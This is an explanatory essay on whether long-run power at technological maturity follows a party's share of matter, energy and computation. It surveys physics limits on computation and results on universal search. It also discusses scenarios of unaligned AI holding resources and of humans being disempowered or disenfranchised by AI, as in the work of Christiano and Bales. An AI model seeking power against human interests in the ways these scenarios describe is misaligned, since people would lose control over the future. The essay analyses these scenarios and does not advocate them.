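# Does control of matter, energy and computation decide long-run power?

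## The claim that power follows resources

Physics limits how good a technology can get. No signal can travel faster than light, for example, and a computer's mass and power supply limit how much it can compute. Some writers on the far future argue that if rival civilisations all last long enough to reach these limits, none will have better tools than the others, and they will differ mainly in how much matter, energy and computation they command. Each would then have power in rough proportion to its resources. This claim is called the proportionality view. Its supporters and critics have developed it mostly in book chapters, talks and posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of them care about it because it bears on how humans would fare beside AI systems much smarter than they are.

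In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human goals, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then end up directing about 99% of what becomes of the universe. One might also fear that 1% is enough for an AI to shape the future if it plans better than its rivals or will do things they refuse to do. Christiano leans towards the hope, with many conditions.

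### What the terms cover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined technological maturity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as having economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. The proportionality view is concerned with a civilisation's know-how, so a mature civilisation could be huge or fit around one dim star, as long as more research would hardly help it.

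In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) gives a candid reason for assuming something so remote. He wanted to describe our descendants a million years from now. Nobody can predict the inventions along the way, so he assumed that those descendants had long since hit limits that we can already foresee. He claimed only a 5% or greater chance that all his assumptions together would fit at least 5% of them.

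In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov expects a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to reach maturity much faster than it can spread through the reachable universe. The reachable universe is the galaxies that a probe leaving today could still get to despite cosmic expansion. If he is right, parties that are already mature will divide up most of those galaxies. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the common picture, in which technology reaches its limit and owners can shape the world as they like, but he wonders whether it is true and whether anyone should want it to be.

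In this argument, resources are matter, usable energy, and the computation that a party can run with them. Hanson lists mass, energy, negentropy and information. (Negentropy is roughly the opposite of disorder, and a mind uses it up whenever it does work.) Neither list includes money. Nesov thinks goods and services are the wrong measure for a superintelligence, since it can make whatever goods it likes from the matter it has. A party's resource share is the fraction of all claimed resources that it controls, so legal title to an asteroid that someone else is mining doesn't count toward it.

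In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power *over* someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition, but a person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can do more than before, and so can the people she cured.

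Bales uses the distinction between power to do things and power over others to criticise a tempting argument that humans will lose power. The argument assumes that AI systems will gain power and that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. Bales objects that these two premises use "power" in different senses. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that things like money and computing hardware help with almost any goal, which concerns power to do things. But one party's gain is another's loss only for power over others. Bales thinks people can repair the argument, for instance by showing that some resources are scarce enough that what one party takes another must do without, or that AI systems would use what they gain to control people.

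The proportionality view is open to the same slip, which separate terms help to avoid. *Capability* is what a mind or group can achieve when nobody opposes it, which is close to Bales's power to do things. *Power* is influence over how the long-run future turns out, including the outcomes that others contest. This differs somewhat from Bales's power over others, since a party can shape the future without commanding anyone. It is closer to what humanity would lose in a third case he describes, disenfranchisement. In one version, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People on Earth might live very well, but they would have no say in nearly everything that happened in the galaxy. They would have ample capability for a good life but almost no power.

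That example also shows why we can't tell who has power from evidence about capability. Both sides could be far more capable than anyone alive today, but shares of influence over the whole future must add up to one, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. At technological maturity, all minds can use equally good designs.
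2. Given the best design, resources set capability.
3. Influence over contested outcomes follows relative capability, roughly in proportion.
4. Holders keep what they hold.

Therefore, at technological maturity, each party's share of long-run power roughly matches its share of resources.

*Design* in the first two premises means a mind's algorithms, architecture and hardware layout, not how much of it someone runs. Designs differ enormously today, and a cleverly designed mind can beat a larger one. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that this advantage is temporary, because there is a best way, or a family of about equally good ways, to turn matter and energy into thinking, and everybody eventually finds it or copies it. The premise requires only that all minds *can* use such a design. A party might still reject the most effective one because it dislikes something about it, for example that minds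 built that way would suffer.

If two minds have the same design but one has ten times as much energy, that one can run for longer, run more copies, or think about bigger problems. Under premise 2, any difference between the two comes from the difference in resources. The premise doesn't imply that the mind with more energy will be ten times better at any particular thing.

The step from there to premise 3 is the largest in the argument, and it is where Bales's equivocation would enter. So far the argument has been about what a mind can do undisturbed. According to premise 3, when two minds want incompatible things, the outcome tilts towards each in proportion to what each can do. But the stronger side could easily win everything, or the two could strike a deal that gives the weaker one more than its strength would suggest.

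The argument depends on the word "proportion". Suppose, for illustration, that capability grows with the square root of resources, and that influence is proportional to capability. Christiano's two parties hold 99 and 1, so their capabilities are about 9.95 and 1, and the AI with 1% of the resources gets about 9% of the influence. Resources still fully determine power, and the richer party still has more of it, but the AI has about nine times the share the argument predicts. The conclusion therefore requires influence to be nearly proportional to resources, not just to increase with them. For that to hold, the relation between resources and capability and the one between capability and influence must both be close to straight lines, or they must bend in opposite directions by the same amount, which would be quite a coincidence.

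Premise 4 is about time, because today's share of resources matters little to the far future if a neighbour can take it next century. People who accept this premise usually think that space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding resources there takes much less effort than seizing them from a prepared holder.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't settle the case Christiano posed. Premise 4 protects what the parties already hold, but it doesn't determine who gets what nobody holds yet. When the parties have divided up only Earth's resources, that is nearly everything in the universe. For 99% of the resources now to become 99% of the influence later, each party's holdings must also grow at about the same rate. Christiano makes a similar assumption, the strategy-stealing assumption that gives his essay its title. It says that whatever strategy one group uses to gain influence, a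 similarly sized group with other values can copy it with similar success. He means *flexible* influence, which its holder can decide later how to use. This matters a good deal for humans, who haven't worked out what they want the universe to be like.

### Who holds which part

The four premises are a reconstruction, and the writers who come nearest to the view each assert some of them and leave others alone.

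Hanson had assumed most of two of these premises by 2008. He assumed that after a million years of searching, technology "no longer improves much, and is almost equally available to everyone", which is premise 1 with a date. He also assumed that the settlers of even a moderately developed site, such as a star with some industry around it, could defend it with far fewer resources than an invader would need for a real chance of taking it. That is most of premise 4, though he allowed that long-distance weapons might be able to destroy a site that nobody could profitably capture. But he didn't conclude that power follows present shares. In his chapter, settlers race at the edge of an expanding civilisation, and those who waste nothing on luxuries pull ahead and have the most influence over what comes next. So one can accept equal technology and defence that is easier than attack, and still think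 that temperament, over a long enough race, decides who ends up with the resources.

Nesov states the physical half of the view most strongly. In the long run, he argues, the only constraints are available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. The amount of matter limits how much computation is possible. The speed of light makes thinking across interstellar distances slow, so it matters how much matter a mind can gather around one star. Expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. He infers that when two mature civilisations meet at a border, neither will have a technological edge, and only the ability to claim territory will matter. Premises 1 and 2 follow almost directly. He is more open on premise 3 than the slogan "power follows resources" suggests, since he adds that the two civilisations might also find reasons in decision theory, the study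 of rational choice, to give up territory or govern it jointly. His claims about physics are much better supported than his claim that every mature mind ends up with the same technology, which he treats as nearly obvious.

Christiano's version is weaker and so easier to defend. He uses the strategy-stealing assumption as a working approximation and examines a list of ways it could fail. His version doesn't require every mind to have the best possible design, or power to match resources exactly. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in ways that matter. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale or that defenders in space have the advantage.

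The bluntest statement of the view comes from the discussion under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about space governance and Dyson swarms, which are vast sets of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The post's author reasons that the Sun has 99.8% of the solar system's mass, that no economy on Earth could compete with whoever captured its output, and that the swarm's owner therefore "has control of the future". The author then retracts much of this, admitting that someone running a Dyson swarm with roughly human-level AI should be scared of a superintelligence on Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the more limited claim that a country dominating the solar system would dominate economically.

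The two remarks are consistent because they apply at different times. The author expects construction of a swarm to start sometime between 2035 and 2060, when one side could easily have much better minds than the other. Premise 1 would then be false, and without it a huge advantage in energy guarantees very little. The fear of the superintelligence is a good reason to doubt that resources decide power before maturity, but not to doubt that they would decide it afterwards.

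### Two claims that sound similar

A different claim, familiar to people who follow the AI industry, is that computing power decides who leads in AI today. It has some support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They combine this with a model in which spending on compute also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and derive that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. If that is right, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress as a whole.

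This shows how fast the frontier moves, not whether design still matters, and there is good evidence that it does. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that puts many tests of AI models on one scale, estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are one year out of date needs about six times its rival's compute to match it, and one two years behind needs about thirty-six times as much. So today a small holder with good ideas can beat a large holder with outdated ones, which premise 1 rules out at maturity.

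The evidence from today's AI therefore bears on the proportionality view less than one might expect. The finding that bigger training runs give better models doesn't show that improvements in design will one day run out. A sixfold yearly gain from software doesn't refute the view either, since everyone agrees that design matters before maturity. The view would be less plausible if we had reason to think that such gains never end, or that one party could keep the best designs to itself forever.

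The proportionality view is a prediction that power follows resources, which is different from the claim that whoever has more resources deserves more say. One can believe the prediction and still find the prospect dreadful. Carlsmith's talk is built around this distinction between might and right, though he accepts that the two sometimes arrive together. When an audience member suggested that market competition rewards goodness, because firms have to give people what they want, he answered that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. He imagined two agents with no consciousness, one trying to maximise the number of staples and the other the number of paperclips, doing excellent business with each other. The market in that world works perfectly well, but it is hard to see what is good about it.

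A few thinkers believe that whatever wins in the long run will also be good. Carlsmith mentions the Jesuit writer Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed this because he saw evolution as a movement towards God. The four premises don't support this further belief about the universe.

Bales considers a harder version of the problem, in which humans and AI systems live in one society, the AI systems have moral status, and they hold most of the influence because there are so many of them. He allows that once such a society exists, it might be just for humans to have only a small say in it. But he doesn't think it follows that people deciding today whether to create those systems should regard the arrangement as desirable.

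## How much computation matter and energy can support

Premise 2 requires that resources can be turned into computation and that computation can be turned into capability. Physicists have studied the first step since 1948, when John von Neumann asked in a lecture whether a computer must give off heat. A computer must do so whenever it discards information.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit, a single 0 or 1. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold either digit, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held. Two states were possible before the reset and only one is possible afterwards. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics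 total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing a bit of memory releases heat because the laws of motion never take two different past states to the same present state, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The information about what the memory cell held therefore has to go somewhere. If it isn't in another cell, it is in the random motion of molecules, where nobody can read it. At room temperature, erasing a bit releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* by Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025).

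The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A civilisation that captured all of this power and used it to erase bits at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space, it could erase a hundred times as many.

The second figure is much harder to reach because the temperature that matters is that of the machine's surface, not the surrounding sky, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine at 3 kelvin needs 100 million times as much surface as one at 300 kelvin to radiate the same power. A shell around the Sun would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's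 distance from the Sun at 300 kelvin, and more than a quarter of a light-year at 3 kelvin. Building the larger shell from the Sun's entire mass, which would leave no Sun to power it, would provide only about 24 grams of material per square metre, making it lighter than office paper.

With the star's output fixed, the number of erasures grows only as the fourth root of the radiator's area, so doubling the number takes sixteen times the area. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) likewise finds strongly diminishing returns from building bigger, colder shells, though computing benefits more from large shells than other kinds of work do.

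### A computer that weighs one kilogram

Landauer's limit applies to erasure. Lloyd asked how fast a computer could run and how much it could remember if only the laws of physics limited it. His example was a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that he called the "ultimate laptop".

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits a computer's speed according to its energy. To carry out a logical operation, a computer must move to a new state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy, and it becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state only when those oscillations are far enough out of step. This takes a long time if the average energy is low.

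The proof is short, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) sets it out in an appendix. Let S(t) measure the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t, so that S = 1 at the start and S = 0 when the two are fully distinguishable. If the mixture contains energy Eₙ with probability pₙ, the real part of S is the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting this into the sum gives

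Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S,

where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level. When S = 0, both its real and imaginary parts vanish, which leaves t ≥ πħ/2E, or h/4E. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations a second.

If all its mass counts as energy (E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), a kilogram of matter can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The machine's design doesn't change this limit. Splitting the energy among a million logic gates makes each gate a million times slower, so parallel and serial machines have the same maximum.

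In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) showed that a system's energy alone does not limit how fast it can compute. He constructed quantum systems whose clock speed becomes arbitrarily large relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. Ruling out such systems also requires limits on how densely information can be stored in space and how fast it can travel. Those limits are plausible, and if they hold, an actor's computing speed depends on the matter and volume it controls as well as its energy.

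The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a one-litre sphere containing a kilogram, that is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd treated his computer's energy as radiation in the most disordered state possible and estimated a much smaller memory of 2 × 10³¹ bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be about 10⁻²⁷ metres across, so it could hold just 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

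Black holes are also an exception to the rule that computation grows in proportion to resources. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so one two-tonne hole could store twice as much as two one-tonne holes. It is unclear how anyone would read that memory, and Lloyd notes that nobody will know whether black holes can compute at all until physicists have a theory of quantum gravity.

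Lloyd's ultimate laptop is a theoretical limit, not a practical design. It would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He also gives a more conservative estimate for ordinary matter, assuming one bit is stored on each atomic nucleus and the atoms' natural electromagnetic interactions perform the logic. A kilogram would then hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity tightens the limits further, to about 10³⁹ operations a second for an atomic computer that performs one operation at a time.

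### How far today's machines are from the limits

KAIROS, a supercomputer at the University of Toulouse, is the most energy-efficient machine on the Green500 ranking. It performed 73.28 billion arithmetic operations per joule in the June list (TOP500, 2026), and Günsch, in *Green500*, reports that it still ranked first with the same figure in November 2026. That is 13.6 trillionths of a joule per operation, nearly 5 billion times Landauer's limit for one bit at room temperature. One arithmetic operation discards many bits, so this comparison somewhat overstates KAIROS's inefficiency, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues also put modern computers about a billion times above the limit. The gap in speed is far wider. The whole machine performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, while Lloyd's figure for one kilogram of ordinary matter is 10⁴⁰.

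Ordinary chips waste energy partly because each logic gate moves millions of electrons (*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, 2025). They also store bits as charge on capacitors and lose the stored energy as heat when they erase those bits. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) identifies this loss as a large part of why erasure uses so much more energy than Landauer's minimum.

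Engineers have cut the energy per operation by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s, when it was about 100 joules, but *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the trend as flattening. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much further CMOS, the technology behind almost all current chips, could improve. They started from Landauer's limit and allowed 10 to 100 times more energy per switch, because a transistor with a weaker energy barrier would lose its bit to thermal noise. They then added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which dominates in modern chips. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ very low-precision operations per joule, which is about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors but still uses about 70,000 times Landauer's limit per operation.

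A mature civilisation would have to abandon current chip technology. Until then, more efficient hardware can make up for a shortage of energy, much as better software can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. In 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that can be run backwards. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. The reversible version takes three bits and returns three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and no information is erased because both inputs are still there.

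A long computation done this way leaves many intermediate results. Instead of erasing them, the machine copies out its answer and then runs every step in reverse until it returns to its starting state. It uses up energy only in setting up the input and writing down the answer. In Lloyd's description, the machine draws the energy for each operation from a battery and returns it afterwards.

Reversible computing takes more memory and more steps than ordinary computing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) discusses research on trading time and memory against the number of irreversible operations. According to *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019), in the most realistic models, driving the computation forward at a finite speed causes a kind of friction, and the energy lost per operation is proportional to the machine's speed.

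Errors keep the energy used in computation from falling to zero. Heat and quantum tunnelling occasionally flip a bit, which adds randomness. A computer can use an error-correcting code to find the bad bit and swap it with a blank spare, but the spare then contains the randomness, and erasing it for reuse dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) conclude in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even civilisations at the limit of what is physically feasible must therefore dissipate some energy.

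Removing errors takes a great deal of power in a very fast machine. If the ultimate laptop made slightly less than one error in every 10 billion operations, by Lloyd's calculation it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of them. That is a little more than the output of the Sun, passing through a surface about the size of a paperback's cover. Reversible logic helps a slower machine enormously. If correcting errors were its only irreversible step and it made one error per million operations, the Sun's output could support about 10⁵³ operations a second at 300 kelvin, a million times the number of erasures the same power could support.

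### Getting the energy out of matter

A party that owns a star can't use all of its energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, and a star fuses only part of its hydrogen. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime.

Black holes can release much more of matter's energy than stars do. Matter spiralling into one heats up and radiates before it crosses the edge. In general relativity, this releases about 6% of the matter's mass if the hole isn't rotating and up to about 42% if it rotates as fast as it can. A civilisation that dropped a star's matter into a fast-spinning hole could get some 600 times as much energy as the star would emit as light in its lifetime. The star's composition wouldn't matter, so even iron, which is useless as fusion fuel, would work.

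Sandberg and colleagues don't regard the burning of stars as much of a loss to a patient civilisation, because more than 99.9% of the mass is still there afterwards. The bigger uncertainty is which matter a civilisation could use. In their inventory of a supercluster, a region about 100 megaparsecs in size, dark matter makes up about 85% of the mass, thin gas between the galaxies another 14%, and stars less than 1%. They think dark matter might yield energy if its particles annihilate, but nobody knows what dark matter is.

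### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, a civilisation might do best to save its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "aestivation hypothesis", after the way some animals lie dormant through a hot summer. They offered it as a reason why we see no aliens. On this account, the oldest civilisations claimed their territory long ago and are now dormant.

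The background radiation will cool as the universe expands until, in about 1.4 trillion years, it falls below the faint radiation that an accelerating universe produces by itself, at around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Each joule would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it would at today's 3 kelvin. At that rate, the mass of the Earth used then would power more computation than the whole observable universe used today.

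The paper's calculations show that the maximum number of erasures would be hard to reach. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, radiating away the heat from erasing a single bit takes about 10¹⁷ years. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the cosmic background reaches in some 270 billion years, quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, and further cooling does not reduce the tunnelling errors. At 10⁻⁸ kelvin, the ordinary matter of a supercluster could power about 10⁹³ erasures, compared with 10¹¹⁵ at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. That is still hundreds of millions of times more than the same energy could power at 3 kelvin.

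Bennett and colleagues replied that the argument tacitly assumes that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the cosmic background. But it can go into anything that isn't already in its most disordered state, and the universe is full of such things.

An engine running on the heat that flows between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of bits, with the entropy going into the cooler body, until the temperatures are equal. It can erase (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits, where S is the pair's total entropy at the start and S_max is their total entropy at the end. The difference S_max − S is the pair's negentropy. The number of bits doesn't depend on the temperature of the cosmic background, so one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error whether it is used today or in a trillion years.

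Under this account, waiting helps a civilisation only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every usable difference within it. Bennett and colleagues add that it can delay that point by walling off some of the background radiation as a cold store for entropy. Because it still controls the store, it can reverse the transfer later, which it can't do once entropy has escaped into open space. A civilisation that lets entropy escape too early wastes a resource it could have used later.

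The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and it removes most of the reason to stay dormant. A shell radiating at 300 kelvin into the sky is still a bad idea, because it can never recover the entropy it sends there. Both sides treat the background as an infinite heat sink, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the finite number of photons within reach might invalidate both arguments.

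The dispute matters a great deal for the proportionality view. If Sandberg and colleagues were right, a patient party with 1% of the resources could eventually do vastly more computation than an impatient one with 99%, and patience would matter far more than the share of resources. If the reply is right, patience helps much less, and the cooling of the universe gives everyone an extra reason to grab matter early, even inert matter, because they need it to build cold stores.

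### Why shares survive, and where they don't

If each unit of resources supports c operations, Christiano's parties with 99% and 1% of the resources also have 99% and 1% of the computation, whatever the value of c. Their shares are the same whether the best possible computer resembles Lloyd's plasma or a slightly better version of today's chips. Physicists could be wrong about c by a factor of 10¹⁰ without undermining premise 2, provided that they are wrong by the same factor for everybody.

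A party's share of computation differs from its share of energy if c, the computation done per unit of energy, differs between parties. If a party with 1% of the energy ran at 3 kelvin and its rival at 300, it would get 100 units of computation to the rival's 99. Such a large gap is unlikely because running colder takes much more radiator area. With sixteen times as much radiator area per watt as its rival, the smaller party would only double its rate, which would raise its share of computation from 1% to about 2%.

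The kind of matter could make a bigger difference. A kilogram near a large spinning black hole can yield far more energy than a kilogram of thin gas between galaxies, which someone must first collect. The largest black holes are also much colder than the background radiation, which makes them excellent places to dump waste heat. Two parties with equal mass could therefore be capable of very different amounts of computation, which is a reason to measure shares in negentropy instead of kilograms. Negentropy is still an incomplete measure, because a party also needs matter to build memory and processors, and one with plenty of energy but little matter can't use the energy quickly.

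How much computation a party gets from its resources also depends on how long it is willing to wait. Reversible computers perform more operations per unit of negentropy when they run slowly, but they get less done per second. A party that expects an attack next century will therefore run its machines fast and lose more energy to friction, so it will do less computation in total than a neighbour that has the same resources but feels safe.

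## Whether mature minds end up with equally good designs

Two parties with the same amount of computation can get very different amounts of thinking out of it if one runs wasteful algorithms. Under Premise 1, this doesn't happen at maturity. The usual argument is that a design is information, so unlike with iron, a party can give it away and still have it, and a spy can copy it without taking it. A party that can't copy a design can search for it independently for as long as it likes. Hanson and Nesov both more or less assume that designs converge.

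Neither of them proves it, but computer scientists have proved something that sounds quite close.

### One program that is almost as fast as any other

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method, now called Levin search or universal search, for solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it is hard to find the two large primes that multiply to a given number, but checking two candidates takes only one multiplication.

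Levin search runs every possible program at once. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Whenever a program stops and prints candidate factors, the method multiplies them to check the answer, and it halts at the first pair that passes. Most programs print wrong answers or never stop, but the check rejects the wrong answers, and the endless programs never get more than their share of the time. If some l-bit program would find the factors in t steps, including the check, Levin search finds them in at most 2ˡ × t steps.

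The penalty of 2ˡ depends on the length of the clever program but not on the size of the number. So, as the blog post *the best algorithm ever* (2023) explains, if any program can factor in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits, Levin search can too, even if nobody knows what that program is. Any party can write Levin search, so no rival can have a method for such problems whose speed advantage keeps growing as the problems get bigger.

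The lead can still be enormous. If the clever program is 310 bits long, about 39 typed characters, Levin search may take 2 × 10⁹³ steps for each step of the clever program. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the ordinary matter of a supercluster could supply enough energy to erase about half that many bits at 10⁻⁸ kelvin.

Hutter (2002) removed this multiplying penalty in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm starts from a specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that gives the right answers, and then does three jobs at the same time.

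- Part A, with 10% of the running time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal logic. When it finds a proof that some program always gives the same answers as the specification, and always within a certain time, it adds the program and its time limit to a list.
- Part B, with another 10%, works out each listed program's time limit for the input at hand and keeps track of which program has the lowest.
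- Part C, with the remaining 80%, runs the current favourite for 1 step, then starts again with whatever is the favourite by then and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, then 8. When a run finishes, it prints the answer and everything stops.

Hutter proved that for any program p that provably solves the problem within t(x) steps on input x, his algorithm needs a time of at most

5 t(x) + d × b(x) + c,

where b(x) is the time it takes to compute the limit t(x), which is usually tiny by comparison, and d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from Part C's doubling. Part C may have to wait until its allowance first exceeds t, and by then the allowance is at most 2t. All its attempts together, including the failed ones, take less than twice the last allowance, so less than 4t. Since Part C gets only 80% of the time, the total is 5t.

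Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and Volker Strassen found one in 1969 whose time grows as n to the power 2.81. If it can be proved that a method exists whose time grows only as n² log n, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

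The "large enough" condition is a problem because Part A has to get through the shorter proofs before it reaches the one it needs, and the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need more than 10²⁴⁰ years for that. Part A could remember its list, so a party would have to run the search only once, but no party could finish it. Hutter acknowledged the size of the constants and asked whether searching for the fastest programs in this sense tends to yield programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggested that it does.

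His theorem also covers only problems that someone can specify exactly, and he notes that it doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones. Most of the problems one would want a powerful mind for are poorly specified, such as predicting what a rival will do next.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) doubts that the constants have to be so large. He notes that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, but people prove Fermat's theorem and design nuclear weapons. He infers that brains must contain some fairly universal and fairly efficient method of guessing. Universal search tries candidate answers in order of program length plus the logarithm of running time, so each bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time. A language that wastes very few bits might make the search practical. Levin suspects that brains have such a language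 built in, because people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he calls this just a feeling.

Levin poses as an open question whether every algorithm for a hard search problem can be beaten tenfold on some infinite set of cases, or whether there is one that can't be. An algorithm that can't be beaten this way would be very close to what premise 1 needs, at least for problems with checkable answers. Human success is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Levin himself says, the proof of a famous theorem draws on the work of many people across a huge number of papers.

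### Problems with no fastest program

The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best program, even if one ignores constant factors. For any chosen speed-up, such as from t steps to the square root of t, there is a problem for which every program is slower than another program by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, and so on without end.

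Taken at face value, the theorem refutes premise 1 for such problems, since a civilisation could always improve its design. Hutter's algorithm avoids this result only by ignoring programs that lack a proof of correctness. The endless sequence of better programs exists, but the programs keep getting longer and no procedure can compute the sequence.

Blum's speedup theorem matters much less to a civilisation with a finite amount of matter. Only finitely many programs fit in its memory, and it will meet only finitely many problems, so one of those programs must solve them using the fewest resources in total. Any given stock of resources therefore has a best design. But a larger stock may have a different one, because a larger memory has room for a longer program or a bigger table of answers worked out in advance. Nobody could try all the alternatives to confirm that they had found the best design.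 Blum constructed his problems for the proof, and ordinary problems may not allow endless speedup, but the theorem rules out any general guarantee that improvement stops.

### What a lasting gap would be worth

A party that permanently gets twice as much thinking as its rival out of each operation is in the same position as if it had an equal design and twice the resources. With 40% of the resources to its rival's 60%, it would do 80 units of thinking to the rival's 60. In Christiano's example, even a fivefold gap, which Hutter's theorem would permit if the constants were zero, would give the AI with 1% of the resources just under 5% of the total thinking. So the proportionality view can hold despite moderate differences in design when the shares are very lopsided, but not when they are close.

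One party could hold such a lead by keeping its design secret, as companies already try to do. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

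Secrecy of this kind has so far delayed rivals only briefly. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year, which puts the companies a few months apart. At maturity, rivals would have millions of years to discover what a secretive party was hiding, so a delay of a few centuries would hardly matter.

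A design could stay secret if nobody could reach it by gradual improvement, just as nobody can find a long password by improving on wrong guesses. But people who hold a password usually chose it. Nobody chose which designs work best, so the first party to find one had to search for it too, and without clues it would have needed extraordinary luck.

A harder case is a design that takes a vast amount of computation to find. Much of a current AI model's ability comes from the numbers it acquired in training, and a rival with fewer resources that can't copy those numbers has to do its own training. If mature minds are like this, a party with 99% of the resources could use a star's whole output to refine its design, and a party with 1% might never match the result. Whoever had more resources would then also have the better design, and power would grow faster than resource share.

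### Whether some minds are of a better kind

So far "better design" has meant doing the same thinking with fewer resources. Some writers believe that minds also differ in what they can think at all.

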